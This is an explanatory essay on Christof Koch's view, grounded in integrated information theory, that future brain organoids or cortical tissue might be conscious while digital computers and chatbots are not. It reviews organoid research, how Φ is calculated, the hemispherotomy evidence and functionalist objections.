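# Christof Koch on whether brain organoids and other biological substrates could be conscious

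## Brain organoids and integrated information theory

A brain organoid is a millimetre-scale, three-dimensional piece of brain-like tissue that researchers grow from human stem cells. The neuroscientist Christof Koch takes the possibility that such tissue could feel something more seriously than the idea of a conscious chatbot, because he defends integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness depends on a system's physical wiring and not on its behaviour.

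Koch worked for 14 years with Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. They looked for the neural correlates of consciousness, the smallest set of neural mechanisms jointly sufficient for an experience. Koch later served as president and chief scientist of the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle, where he is now an investigator. In *Christof Koch on Consciousness and Integrated Information*, he told the physicist Sean Carroll how his thinking has changed. Even if neuroscientists learn exactly which neurons go with being bored, they still won't know why it is those neurons and not others, and the finding won't help them much in judging whether a fetus or a machine is conscious. For such cases Koch now relies on integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi originated.

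Consciousness here means any experience at all, so an organoid would not need to think to be conscious. In *Is Consciousness Everywhere?*, Koch equates consciousness with awareness or feeling, and it requires neither language nor intelligence. *Brain organoids, consciousness, ethics and moral status* (Jeziorski, Brandt and colleagues, 2023), which Koch co-signed, adopts much the same definition. It adds that experiences differ in moral weight, since bare sensory input may matter less than pain.

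### How researchers grow organoids, and what the tissue lacks

Researchers make brain organoids from a few skin or blood cells. They convert these into stem cells, which can still become many kinds of cell, and then let them develop into neurons under conditions that allow three-dimensional growth. *Why brain organoids are not conscious yet* (Kosik, 2024) describes the resulting organoid as only a few millimetres in size but containing a large variety of brain cells and producing a steady stream of electrical signals.

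Researchers grow brain organoids by unguided or guided methods. In unguided methods the cells organise themselves, and which brain regions appear depends largely on chance. An early protocol by Madeline Lancaster and colleagues produced cerebral cortex, midbrain and hindbrain within a single organoid, according to the review *Cerebral Organoids as an Experimental Platform for Human Neurogenomics*. Guided methods use added factors and small molecules to steer the cells towards one region. Both can produce layers that resemble the developing neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain that neuroscientists link most strongly to consciousness. Researchers can also fuse organoids of different regions into an assembloid. Jeziorski and colleagues cite a case in which connections grew in both directions between a cortical organoid and an organoid of the thalamus, which passes sensory signals to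 the cortex.

Organoids are very small compared with any mammal's brain. Koch writes that a honey bee packs about a million neurons into the volume of a grain of quinoa, at ten times the density of human neocortex, which implies that a piece of cortex that size has something like 100,000 neurons. Organoids can be several times larger than a quinoa grain, and common estimates run up to a few million cells, not all of them neurons. A rat's brain has roughly 200 million neurons, so even a large organoid has perhaps a hundredth as many cells. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, according to the organoid researcher Sergiu Pașca in *Sergiu Pasca on What We Can Learn from Artificial Brain Organoids* (Carroll, 2026).

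An organoid also lacks much of what surrounds and organises neurons in a real brain. Organoids have no blood vessels or microglia, the brain's immune cells, and often have no living cells at the centre. Their cells stay immature. The upper layers of the cortex, which expanded greatly in human evolution and contain much of its local circuitry, do not form as they do in a fetus. Pașca says the human brain has close to 2,000 cell types, and organoids have far fewer. Organoids also have no body. A fetal brain receives signals from a gut and moves limbs, but Kosik points out that an organoid can get outside input only through electrical stimulation from electrodes.

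It is unclear how much these gaps matter. Anyone who thinks that experience requires a body acting in an environment will consider the last one decisive. Jeziorski and colleagues, more cautiously, observe that people with badly disorganised brains, for instance from hydrocephalus, can clearly be conscious, and conclude that nobody knows how closely the tissue would have to match normal anatomy to be conscious.

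### Brain waves in a dish

In 2019, Cleber Trujillo and colleagues published the result that did most to raise the question, a set of recordings from guided cortical organoids. *Functional Characterization of Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Models of the Brain* recounts that they recorded weekly over ten months using multielectrode arrays, which are plates studded with tiny electrodes. Over that time the neurons fired more, burst more often and became more synchronized. The team also found nested oscillations, in which the phase of a slow wave modulates a faster one. According to *Progress of Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell Technologies to Understand Genetic Epilepsy*, experiments with drugs that block particular kinds of signalling showed that excitatory and inhibitory neurons both helped to produce and sustain the waves. Another review, *GABAergic interneuron diversity and organization*,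 connects growing network complexity in cortical organoids to the share of inhibitory neurons, which reached about 15% at ten months.

Trujillo's team then compared the organoids' activity with preterm infants' electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record brain activity from the scalp. Because the skull blurs what an EEG picks up and an organoid has no skull, the researchers dropped every feature that the skull would distort and kept measures of timing, such as how often bursts of activity occur. The organoids resembled the infants on some of these measures. Jeziorski and colleagues defend the comparison as reasonable but deny that it shows functional equivalence between an organoid and a developing cortex. Their senior author, Alysson Muotri, also led the 2019 work, so he had no motive to play the result down.

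The resemblance is weak evidence of experience, because two networks can burst at similar rates with quite different wiring. It is also unclear what age of brain an organoid corresponds to. Lavazza (2020), in *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness*, cites gene-expression data that match cortical tissue grown for two and a half months to a fetal brain 19 to 24 weeks after conception. Kosik regards such matching as highly problematic, because separate genes control the timing of different parts of development. Even a perfect match would not settle whether an organoid has experiences, because it is unclear what a preterm infant experiences.

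A more basic difficulty is that brain waves also occur without consciousness. Slow waves cross the cortex in deep, dreamless sleep, and during a generalised seizure the patient is unconscious even though neural activity is intense and highly synchronous. The recordings do show that human neurons in a dish can organise themselves into an active network without signals from a body.

Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, had already named organoids among the cases where the ordinary evidence for consciousness is lacking. An organoid has no behaviour to observe, and scientists found the neural correlates of consciousness by studying people who could report what they saw, so any judgement about organoids has to rest on theory. Kosik reviewed the main families of theories and found it hard to see how a current organoid could satisfy any of them. He thought IIT was a possible exception, though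 a dubious one.

### From experience to Φ

Most theories of consciousness start with what the brain does when someone is conscious. Tononi instead started with properties that he takes to be true of every possible experience, then asked what a physical system would have to be like to account for them. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) sets out the current version of the theory, which has five such properties beyond the bare fact that experience exists. In the right-hand column, "substrate" means the physical parts whose interactions are supposed to make up the experience.

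| Every experience is | On waking in a bedroom | So the substrate must |
|---|---|---|
| intrinsic | the experience exists for the person having it | have causes and effects within itself |
| specific | the wall is a wall, and it is white | select one particular cause state and effect state |
| unitary | the left side and the right side are not two experiences | do so as a whole, beyond what its separate parts do |
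| definite | the scene in front is included, the wall behind the head is not | consist of one set of parts, with a border |
| structured | the body is on the bed, the bed in the room | contain smaller groups of parts with overlapping causes and effects |

Albantakis and colleagues call the step from experience to substrate an inference to a good explanation. Because it isn't a deduction, a critic can accept everything the left side of the table says about experience and still reject what the right side says about the substrate. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), who are sympathetic to the theory's ambitions, point out in *Integrated information theory* that definiteness is not obvious from introspection, though they consider it a reasonable assumption.

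The next step is to put a number on the third requirement. A system has causal power over itself to the extent that its present state changes the odds of its own past and future states. To find out, one sets the system in each of its possible states and notes how probable each next state is. Then one cuts the system into parts, replacing the signals that cross the cut with random noise, and sees how far the probabilities fall. For effects, Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2022), in *System Integrated Information*, define the loss as

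p × log₂(p / p_cut)

where p is the probability that the intact system gives to its selected next state and p_cut is the probability after the cut. A parallel calculation covers causes, and the smaller of the two results counts. The cut that counts is the system's weakest link, meaning the one that does least damage relative to the number of connections it could have severed. What the system loses there is its integrated information, Φ.

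In a simple example, two units, A and B, are each on or off, and each copies the other's state at every step. If both are on now, both are certain to be on at the next step, so p is 1. Cutting the connection from B to A makes A equally likely to be on or off next. The probability that both are on then falls to one half, and the loss is 1 × log₂(1 / ½), or one bit. Cutting only the other connection also causes a loss of one bit, and cutting both causes a loss of two. Φ is above zero because every cut causes a loss.

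If the connection from B to A is removed and something outside the pair keeps A on, the pair becomes a one-way chain in which A drives B. Cutting from A to B still makes a difference. But the definition also allows a cut from B to A, which replaces B's influence on A with noise. B has no influence on A, so the probability stays at 1, and log₂(1/1) is zero. Φ depends on the cut that makes the least difference, so Φ for the pair is zero. Calculating backwards to causes doesn't change the result for either circuit. The definition allows one-way cuts because a part that can't affect the rest, or can't be affected by it, doesn't belong to the system from the system's own point of view. Φ is also zero for a longer chain with any number of units, as long as nothing feeds back.

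The last step is to find the borders. Many overlapping sets of parts will usually have some Φ, but IIT assigns experience only to the set whose Φ is higher than that of any set overlapping it, called the complex. In a three-unit network that Albantakis and colleagues work through, one unit alone has a Φ of 0.06, all three together have 0.13, and a pair has 0.17. The pair is the complex, and the third unit stays outside it although it has connections to both. Tononi and Koch use the same rule to deny that two people in conversation make up a joint mind, since the two brains influence each other far less than the neurons within each brain do.

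IIT 4.0 uses two quantities. Small φ measures the loss under the cut and identifies the complex. Capital Φ is the sum of the integrated information of all the causes, effects and overlaps inside the complex, and it measures the amount of consciousness. Koch generally uses a single Φ for both, as the 2014 version of the theory did, and this is enough for the argument about organoids.

In integrated information theory, a silent neuron that could have fired still contributes to Φ because it affects what the network may do next, whereas a neuron that a drug has disabled does not. Recordings of spontaneous activity like Trujillo's therefore bear on Φ only indirectly, as hints about the underlying wiring. Nobody can simply measure the Φ of an organoid. Barrett and colleagues stress that researchers have computed it only for toy networks, never for a real physical system. The formula needs the next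 state to depend on the present state alone, but in the usual models of brain activity it also depends on earlier states, so the calculation has no defined result. Claims that an organoid has high or low Φ are therefore inferences from its anatomy.

### Why the number of neurons does not settle it

The best-known example of this reasoning is the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement and contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Tononi and Koch report that patients who lose part or even nearly all of it have slurred speech and an unsteady gait but do not complain that their experience has diminished. If consciousness simply increased with the number of neurons, such damage should greatly reduce it.

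They attribute this to wiring. The cerebellum consists of small sheet-like modules that receive signals and send out results largely independently of one another, so a cut between modules would lose little integrated information. In the cortex, specialised areas interact quickly and in both directions, so any cut would lose a lot. This fits the theory well, but neurologists knew the facts about the cerebellum long before Tononi proposed the theory, so the case counts as an explanation, not a successful prediction.

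We can conclude from the patients' testimony that the cerebellum adds little to the experience of the person speaking, but not that it has no experience of its own. Under IIT, one skull can contain several separate complexes, only one of which can talk, so Tononi and Koch have to rely on the theory's account of the wiring to rule out the others. An organoid can't talk either, and its few million cells don't settle whether it feels anything, just as the cerebellum's 69 billion don't. On IIT, the answer depends on how many of those cells form loops with one another.

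## What Koch has said about conscious organoids

Koch sees no reason to believe that present organoids are conscious, but thinks future ones could be. He addressed future organoids first, in an April 2018 *Nature* article he signed with the bioethicist Nita Farahany and 15 others. As the magazine Proto (2018) reported, they warned that later organoids might feel "pleasure, pain or distress", and that the ethical problems would grow as the tissue came closer to a working human brain.

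Koch's best-known remark dates from 29 August 2019, the day Trujillo and colleagues published their recordings of brain waves. He told The New York Times (2019) that "the closer we come to his goal", the more likely researchers are to get a brain capable of feeling "pain, agony and distress". He meant the goal of Muotri, who said in Upworthy Science's *Biologists are Growing Mini-Brains. What If They Become Conscious?* that researchers should copy the human brain as closely as possible, even if the copy turned out to have human consciousness. So Koch was predicting what a near-copy of a human brain might feel, not attributing pain to the pinhead-sized organoids then in Muotri's laboratory.

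On 4 October 2019 Koch gave a talk in San Diego, *Consciousness in Cerebral Organoids* (2019). The reporter for Upworthy Science who heard him at the conference there found him much less apprehensive than the newspaper had made him seem. Koch doubted that organoids had become conscious, and he defended the research as a way to fight illnesses such as Parkinson's disease, from which his father died. This is consistent with his August remark, which was about future organoids rather than existing ones.

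On a slide in *Consciousness in Neural Chimeras & Organoids*, a presentation for the US National Academies on 10 August 2020, Koch wrote that there is no reason to believe that organoids "as of 2020, are conscious in any meaningful sense", but that stem-cell biology could produce organoids with features that would count as hallmarks of consciousness in a human brain. The wording came from a draft that he had submitted with nine co-authors. A journal accepted the final paper, by Jeziorski and colleagues, in March 2022 and printed it in 2023. The final version has "2022" in place of "2020" and otherwise leaves the two statements almost unchanged.

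Koch titled the slide "Current Consensus", which slightly overstated the agreement. At the Society for Neuroscience's 2019 meeting, researchers from a small San Diego laboratory had called for a partial moratorium, arguing that the field might already have crossed an ethical line.

Koch made his most recent statement on the subject in an episode of the John Templeton Foundation's *Templeton Ideas Podcast* released on 4 June 2026. The host, Tom Burnett, asked whether someone who wanted to build a conscious entity would do better to start from neurons, and mentioned organoids and "cortical carpets" (large sheets of lab-grown cortex). Koch said this could work in principle and might even achieve "high consciousness". He also wondered why anyone would want to do it, since machines can write reports and answer e-mail without feeling anything.

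Koch's statements about future organoids became more specific. The jointly signed statements of 2020 and 2022 mention only features that would be hallmarks of consciousness in a human brain. In 2026 Koch, speaking for himself, allowed that organoids could have consciousness itself, and a good deal of it. He did not call an existing organoid conscious in any of these statements. But he also did not repeat in 2026 the earlier denial that existing organoids are conscious, so that denial strictly covers only the organoids of 2022.

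### What a conscious organoid would need

In the 2026 interview Koch said that for an organoid to be conscious, its tissue would have to be cortex, because cortex is the substrate of consciousness in humans. There would have to be enough of it, though he gave no figure. It would also need the "milieu" of a normal brain, including its excitability and its neurotransmitters, the chemicals neurons use to signal to one another.

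Jeziorski and colleagues explain why the surroundings matter by distinguishing the parts of the brain that make up an experience from the background conditions that let it occur, such as a beating heart. They put certain networks in the cortex in the first group and the brainstem in the second. The brainstem contains more than forty distinct cell groups that regulate sleep, waking and arousal, and it supplies the cortex with substances such as dopamine, but it does not provide the content of experience. They treat the thalamus mainly as a background condition too.

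It seems to follow that a cortical carpet would not need a brainstem if something else, perhaps the fluid around it, could do the brainstem's chemical work. Koch did not say this explicitly, and nobody has shown that a fluid could do it. Jeziorski and colleagues describe a more direct route, which is to fuse cortical, thalamic and brainstem organoids into one assembloid. Researchers have already grown all three kinds separately. Jeziorski and colleagues expect scientists to move in this direction anyway, because a more complete model is more useful for studying disease, so consciousness could arise without anyone intending it. For example, a researcher testing a new painkiller might try to recreate in an organoid the neural state of a person in pain.

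They also doubt that the copy would have to be perfect. They add microcephaly and anencephaly to the example of hydrocephalus, in which fluid distorts the brain without abolishing consciousness. The argument is good as far as shape goes, and it suits IIT, since the theory is about which parts affect which, and a bent network can keep its connections. But someone with hydrocephalus still has a thalamus, a brainstem, a blood supply and a body, so the condition is weak evidence about tissue that lacks them. Anencephaly is an awkward example because infants with it are born without most of the cerebral hemispheres, and whether they feel anything is disputed. If they clearly did, it would be hard to maintain the paper's claim elsewhere that cortex is necessary for human experience.

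Under IIT, a conscious organoid would not automatically suffer. It would feel pain only if its causes and effects had the same kind of structure that corresponds to pain in a human brain, as Owen, Huang and colleagues (2023) work out in *Theoretical Neurobiology of Consciousness Applied to Human Cerebral Organoids*. This makes sense of Koch's 2019 warning, because the more closely researchers copy the brain, the more likely they are to copy that structure. The warning applies less obviously to a carpet of cortex that isn't modelled on a whole brain.

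### Faint experience and "any meaningful sense"

Koch's denial that present organoids are conscious is hard to reconcile with his own theory. According to Owen and colleagues, IIT implies that an organoid is conscious if and only if it contains a maximum of Φ, however small, and that the higher its Φ, the more conscious it is. They note that even a single photodiode, a light sensor, could be minimally conscious under the theory. Koch accepts much of this. In Nautilus' *What Counts as Consciousness* (2024), he placed consciousness on a gradient and suggested that a bacterium, with its billion interacting proteins, may feel "a little bit like something". In 2026 he suggested that a single cell may feel "an itsy bit". By his own estimate, an organoid has up to a million cells, including neurons that signal to one another, so it is hard to see why it would feel nothing if a single cell may feel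 something.

IIT allows for the possibility that an organoid as a whole is not conscious. According to the theory, when sets of parts overlap, only the set with the highest Φ is conscious. If the molecules within each cell were more tightly integrated than the cells are with one another, each cell would be its own complex and the organoid would not be one. The dish would then contain up to a million very faint experiences, none belonging to the organoid as a whole. Koch did not use this argument in 2020 or 2022, and nobody has done the calculation that would support it.

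More probably, the words "in any meaningful sense" are meant to leave room for a trace of experience. Jeziorski and colleagues define consciousness so broadly that an organoid with even the faintest feeling would be conscious, and the qualification lets them set that possibility aside. It also suited them because not all of them were committed to IIT. They describe the theory alongside its main rival, global neuronal workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and they refer readers to IIT's critics. The phrase "no reason to believe" describes the evidence, so it is a weaker claim than "not conscious".

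This reading makes Koch consistent but leaves the verdict rather vague. IIT has no threshold above zero at which experience begins to be meaningful, and nobody can measure how far above zero an organoid's Φ is. Oddly, as Owen and colleagues point out, nothing in the theory restricts the question to brain tissue. Under IIT, a kidney organoid with a maximum of Φ would be conscious too. If Koch's remark about single cells is taken seriously, it should extend to kidney cells, and neurons would then be set apart by how much Φ they could reach together.

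### The culture that played Pong

Montoya and Montoya (2023), in *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?*, go further than Koch and argue that one culture, DishBrain, may already be conscious. DishBrain was a flat layer of human or mouse cortical cells, so it was not an organoid, despite the paper's title. Brett Kagan and colleagues connected it to a simulated game of Pong. Electrodes stimulated one area according to the ball's position, and activity in two other areas moved the paddle. The cells then received different stimulation depending on whether the paddle hit or missed the ball. Rallies grew longer over time, and control dishes with non-neural cells or no cells showed no comparable learning.

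Montoya and Montoya assert that Φ in the culture is above zero, but they did not calculate it. They write that a value "plainly different from 0" can be deduced from the cells' firing rate. It can't, because a thousand unconnected neurons could all fire rapidly, especially under electrical stimulation, and their Φ as a group would be zero. The Φ of a long one-way chain of neurons would also be zero. Montoya and Montoya reject a rival theory as an explanation because the feedback it requires between brain areas is "very limited" in the culture. This undercuts their own case, since IIT also requires feedback.

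Their conclusion may still be true if IIT is true, because cultured neurons form some loops, and even two units that copy each other have a Φ above zero. But since such a simple system has one, a Φ above zero would be very weak evidence that anything in the dish has an experience worth worrying about.

Montoya and Montoya also infer a *high* Φ from the culture's learning. Kosik finds the statistical evidence for learning in that experiment weak, and more recent measurements suggest that learning and integration do not always go together. In *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks*, Mayama, Akita and colleagues (2025) ran 27 experiments on 12 cultures of separated neurons. Two hidden sources, each on or off, determined the odds that each of 32 electrodes would deliver a pulse. Over 100 sessions, the neurons came to respond differently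 depending on which source was on.

The researchers then estimated integration with a stand-in for Φ. They calculated how much information each pair of recording sites carried jointly beyond what the two carried separately, and treated the result as the strength of the link between them. The score was the smallest total link strength that had to be cut to split the network. On average, it rose early and then fell back or levelled off at a lower value, while the accuracy of the network's responses kept improving. The score correlated only loosely with accuracy (0.38 on average) and much more strongly with how far each stimulus shifted the network's implied estimate of the sources (0.89). Better performance is therefore a poor guide to integration, at least on this measure. Mayama and colleagues caution that the score is not Φ as IIT defines it and is not direct evidence of consciousness.

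### The missing thalamus

Upworthy Science reports that at the San Diego conference, the philosopher Patricia Churchland cited research suggesting that consciousness in mammals requires, at a minimum, networks connecting the cortex and the thalamus. Muotri's organoids consisted only of cortex. Churchland thought it would take at least ten years before the question of organoid consciousness became serious, partly because the thalamus has a very complex architecture. Koch replied that ten years earlier nobody would have believed that a stem cell could yield an entire retina, and he was unwilling to rule out the same for the thalamus.

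Koch and Churchland did not disagree about existing organoids. Koch's slide lists Churchland as a co-author of the 2020 draft, although the published paper only thanks her for her input. They disagreed about how soon the missing part would arrive, and Koch has some evidence on his side. Jeziorski and colleagues cite a fused organoid from 2019, the year of the conference, with connections running both ways between cortex and thalamus. They concede that such tissue is far from reproducing the connections in a living brain, so Churchland's point about architecture still holds.

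Transplantation is another way to supply the connections. Kosik describes an experiment in which researchers placed human cortical organoids in the brains of newborn rats. The organoids received input from the rats' thalamus and cortex, the human cells responded to sensation, and activating them with light could make the rats seek a reward. This shows that organoid tissue can use signals from a thalamus if it has one, but not that an organoid can be conscious by itself. Owen and colleagues observe that, on IIT, the human cells might become part of the rat's own complex, in which case any experience would be the rat's.

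A deeper disagreement is about the role of the thalamus. Koch and his co-authors think it is a background condition for experience, in which case something artificial might replace it. If it is instead part of what makes up an experience, a sheet of pure cortex could never be conscious.

### Cortex without a body

Koch said in 2026 that most people would accept in principle that a cortical carpet could be conscious. Some scientists would not accept this for any amount of brain tissue, because they hold that consciousness exists only in a living body that regulates itself and acts on its surroundings.

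One reply is that people have vivid experiences while dreaming, when they barely move and take in little of the world. Jeziorski and colleagues are cautious about this reply because dreams often incorporate sounds and other outside stimuli, and are linked to muscle twitches and the sense of balance, so a dreaming brain is not fully cut off. Dreamers have also had bodies all their lives, whereas an organoid has never had one, so dreams show at most that a brain can do without much current input once it has developed normally. Kosik argues that an organoid differs even from the philosopher's brain in a vat because it has no memory of a body, and he thinks there is nothing for it to be aware of.

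*Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, by Cecconi, Laureys and Annen, discusses a proposal by Tim Bayne and colleagues that some brain tissue might be an "island of awareness", conscious even though it receives no sensory input and can't produce movement. Organoids are one candidate. Another is the human cortex after hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy in which surgeons disconnect a diseased hemisphere from almost everything else but leave it in the skull. The patient wakes up and talks using the other hemisphere, but nobody can question the isolated one.

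Brain scans of the isolated hemisphere have given mixed results. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (2026) reports that a network of regions typically active when the mind turns inward survives the operation. But in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020) concluded that the isolated side has a lower level of consciousness. Surviving networks are weak evidence of consciousness because they can also persist under anaesthesia and in deep sleep, as the preprint *Hemispherotomy* points out.

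Electrical recordings point more clearly towards unconsciousness. In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) found that the disconnected cortex keeps producing the slow waves of sleep while the patient is awake. Bayne, a co-author, is not hostile to the idea of such islands. If mature human cortex, which developed in a body and still has its blood supply, falls into something like deep sleep when surgeons isolate it, a much smaller and less mature piece of cortex in a dish is probably not awake either.

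The finding does not settle the dispute about bodies. The operation cuts the hemisphere off from the senses and muscles, but it also cuts the pathways by which deeper parts of the brain keep the cortex aroused. The loss of arousal alone could explain the slow waves. If so, the recordings support Koch's 2026 condition that cortex needs the chemistry and excitability of a normal brain, but they do not show what would happen if someone restored these in isolated tissue. The hemisphere was also diseased before the surgery, so it is an imperfect model of healthy cortex.

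### Who has to prove what

Kosik's paper is the best statement of the sceptical case, but its claim is modest. Its title says that organoids are not conscious *yet*. Kosik rules out consciousness with current or near-future technology, but leaves open whether a more perfect organoid could be conscious. He grants that organoids spontaneously produce structured activity that looks ready to encode experience, but doubts that this readiness amounts to having experience.

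Wood, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*, object to more categorical sceptics. They argue that organoids are human brain cells carrying out the genetic programme that leads to consciousness in a normal brain, and that scientists value organoids because they follow that programme so well. In their view, sceptics must therefore explain why consciousness, unlike other functions, should fail to appear as the tissue matures. Wood, Wang and colleagues also expect the present limits on size, blood supply and cell types to be temporary.

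This is a fair complaint against anyone who claims to know that organoids will never be conscious, but it is weaker as a positive argument. A fetal brain needs a blood supply and signals from the rest of the body to follow its programme, and organoids stop maturing partly because they lack these. Wood and colleagues write that organoids continue towards maturity "unless actively hindered", but so far researchers have had to supply each missing ingredient. Wood and colleagues also concede that a mature network might be an "empty house", with the right activity but no experience.

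Koch agrees with Kosik about organoids up to 2022 and with Wood and colleagues about what may come later. Wood and colleagues restrict their argument to assembloids and organoids that contain several brain regions, because they think tissue from a single region may lack the necessary integration. Koch, however, thinks his cortical carpet could be highly conscious even though it would be tissue from a single region.

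## Why neural tissue might qualify and a digital computer does not

Koch takes a sheet of cortex seriously and dismisses the idea of a conscious chatbot for the same reason, which is how the physical parts of each affect one another. His argument against digital computers has four steps:

1. An experience is identical to a system's causal power over itself.
2. Only physical parts have causal power, so in a computer it belongs to the chips and not to the program.
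3. Each neuron in the cortex connects with thousands of others, often in loops, whereas a transistor connects with only a few.
4. A digital computer therefore has very low Φ whatever program it runs, even if the program simulates a human brain.

IIT's central claim is that experience is causal power, so the argument depends on accepting the theory. To explain why software has no such power, Tononi and Koch compare consciousness to mass. A computer that simulates a giant star does not bend space-time as the star would. Likewise, a computer that simulates a brain contains no neurons that act on one another, only transistors, so one should analyse the transistors.

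In his 2026 interview with the John Templeton Foundation, Koch said that a cortical neuron may receive input from 10,000 to 100,000 others and send output to as many, while a transistor communicates with three or four. Common estimates for neurons are at or below the bottom of his range, and an organoid's immature neurons presumably have even fewer connections, but the difference is still large.

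But the number of connections can't be the whole explanation. Purkinje cells, the large neurons of the cerebellum, receive more inputs than cortical neurons do, yet Koch doesn't think the cerebellum contributes to our experience. Units with few connections can also form a system with high Φ. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) shows two six-unit networks. One, in which signals run mostly one way, has a Φ (capital phi) of 0.48, while the other, a lattice with many loops, has a Φ of 11,452. A computer's low Φ must therefore come largely from how its transistors are arranged, not just from how few neighbours each one has.

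### A four-unit circuit and the computer that simulates it

In 2014 Tononi and Koch only suspected that a computer would break up into many small complexes. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, including Koch, did the calculation for a very small computer in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024). Four of them, not including Koch, summarise the work in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025).

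The computer simulates a circuit called PQRS, after its four units. Each unit is on or off, so the circuit has 16 possible states, and each state determines the next. The computer has 117 units and a conventional design. Its program is a table of what follows each state of PQRS. Data registers hold the current state, a multiplexer uses it to look up the next one in the table, and a buffer holds the result until the clock signals the registers to load it. The computer takes eight updates to simulate one update of the circuit, but it reproduces the circuit's sequence of states indefinitely.

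The four units of PQRS form a single complex with a Φ of 391.25. The computer as a whole is not a complex, because it can be cut in a way that makes no difference. It breaks up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. One reason may be that the clock controls when the registers change but they don't control the clock, so the two are related like the one-way pair of units whose Φ is zero. Marshall and colleagues also blame bottlenecks, the central components through which a conventional computer routes its signals.

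The computer's causal structure doesn't change to match what it simulates. When the researchers reprogrammed the computer to simulate a different four-unit circuit instead of PQRS, the new circuit had a very different causal structure, but the computer still consisted of simple, stereotyped complexes. Treating larger components such as logic gates or registers as the units did not make the two structures match. Marshall and colleagues argue that a bigger computer of the same design could simulate a system of any size but would be just as fragmented.

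This calculation assumes IIT, so it shows what the theory implies about computers, not whether the theory is true. Applying the result from the 117-unit model computer to real machines is also an extrapolation. Unlike that computer, the processors that run language models carry out thousands of operations in parallel, and nobody has calculated Φ for one.

Under IIT, even low Φ implies some experience. The 117-unit computer contains 24 very faint experiences, none of which belongs to the computer as a whole. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) describes such a machine as an aggregate of "dust". Koch said in 2026 that a digital computer "wouldn't really feel like much".

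### Neuromorphic and quantum computers

Koch thinks that consciousness could in principle arise in any type of material, not only in biological tissue. When his interviewer asked whether it needs neurons, he compared it to life, which nobody thinks depends on a magic substance. Under IIT, two systems with the same causal structure have the same experience, whatever they are made of. Koch said that neuromorphic and quantum computers could be very different from today's machines, though both are in their infancy.

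A neuromorphic computer's hardware resembles a network of neurons, with many units that work in parallel and signal directly to one another, without the bottlenecks of a conventional machine. Marshall and colleagues expect this to favour high Φ but have not yet shown that it does. They propose to have a model neuromorphic computer simulate a small circuit and then to calculate the model's Φ. The model might have very little causal power over itself, or a rich causal structure like that of the circuit. It might also have a rich structure unrelated to the circuit. In that case, according to IIT, the machine would be conscious, but its experience would have nothing to do with what it was computing.

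Koch included quantum computers because their qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, can be entangled. Describing entangled qubits separately leaves out part of their joint state, so Koch regards them as one irreducible system, which could have high Φ. But the usual formula for Φ does not cover entangled qubits, and researchers have only begun to work out a quantum version.

### Intelligence and consciousness

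Koch thinks of intelligence as the ability to do things, especially to learn and adapt, and of consciousness as feeling. For example, he would need intelligence to cope if someone left him in central Moscow, since he speaks no Russian. A bad toothache can fill a person's whole consciousness, but there is nothing particularly intelligent about it.

Koch says that intelligence and consciousness go together in animals, but that engineers can separate them. An organoid might be conscious with very little practical intelligence, whereas ChatGPT looks very intelligent but he sees "no evidence whatsoever" that it is conscious. He does not count a language model's declarations of love as evidence, because the model learned to predict words from books in which people write about love.

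Tononi and Koch suggest why evolution would favour integrated brains. They cite simulations in which creatures with small artificial brains evolved over 60,000 generations to get through mazes. The better adapted the creatures were, the more integrated information their brains had. When units and connections are scarce, an integrated network can fit in more functions than separate modules can. Engineers have less need for integration because they can add more transistors. If this is right, behaviour is a reasonable guide to consciousness in animals but a poor one in machines. However, simulations of small brains in mazes are weak evidence about how real brains evolved.

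Chandaria and colleagues agree that intelligence and consciousness are different in principle, but expect them to be harder to separate in practice. They find that general intelligence needs many of the features that theories treat as signs of consciousness, so on some theories a more capable AI is also a stronger candidate for consciousness. In their illustrative model, the credence that current language models are conscious ranges from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on how one reads the evidence and which kind of theory one favours. They do not offer this range as an estimate of the real probability, but it shows how much of Koch's confidence about chatbots comes from his confidence in IIT.

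### Functionalist objections

Computational functionalists hold that anything that performs the right computations is conscious. Koch calls this a metaphysical belief that is widespread in universities and technology companies. A functionalist can answer the comparison with the star by pointing out that although a simulated star has no gravity, a simulated calculator really does add. If feeling is more like adding than like gravity, a simulated brain would feel. The comparison therefore illustrates Koch's view but gives a functionalist no reason to accept it.

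The PQRS example also does less damage to functionalism than it seems to. Chandaria and colleagues point out that the circuit and the computer produce the same outputs by different algorithms. Many functionalists care about how a system arrives at its outputs, so they can agree that a machine looking up answers in a table lacks something that PQRS has. A detailed brain simulation that reproduced every interaction between neurons would be a harder case for them. Findlay and colleagues are more tentative about this case, concluding that a computer could simulate our behaviour without our experience, "possibly even by simulating the neurons in our brain".

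Some functionalists have moved closer to Koch's position. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) requires a conscious machine to physically have the right causal organisation, not just contain a description of it. On this view, whether a stored-program computer qualifies depends on how its hardware and running software are organised. The remaining dispute is over whether the organisation of running software counts as real causal organisation, and Koch thinks it doesn't.

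Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, criticises IIT's anti-functionalism using variations on a well-known thought experiment. Surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that respond in exactly the same way. The person's behaviour never changes, so they go on saying that everything feels normal. Under IIT, the experience can survive if the new parts are physically connected as the old ones were. If a central computer does the neurons' work instead, the experience should largely disappear, even though the person continues to describe it.

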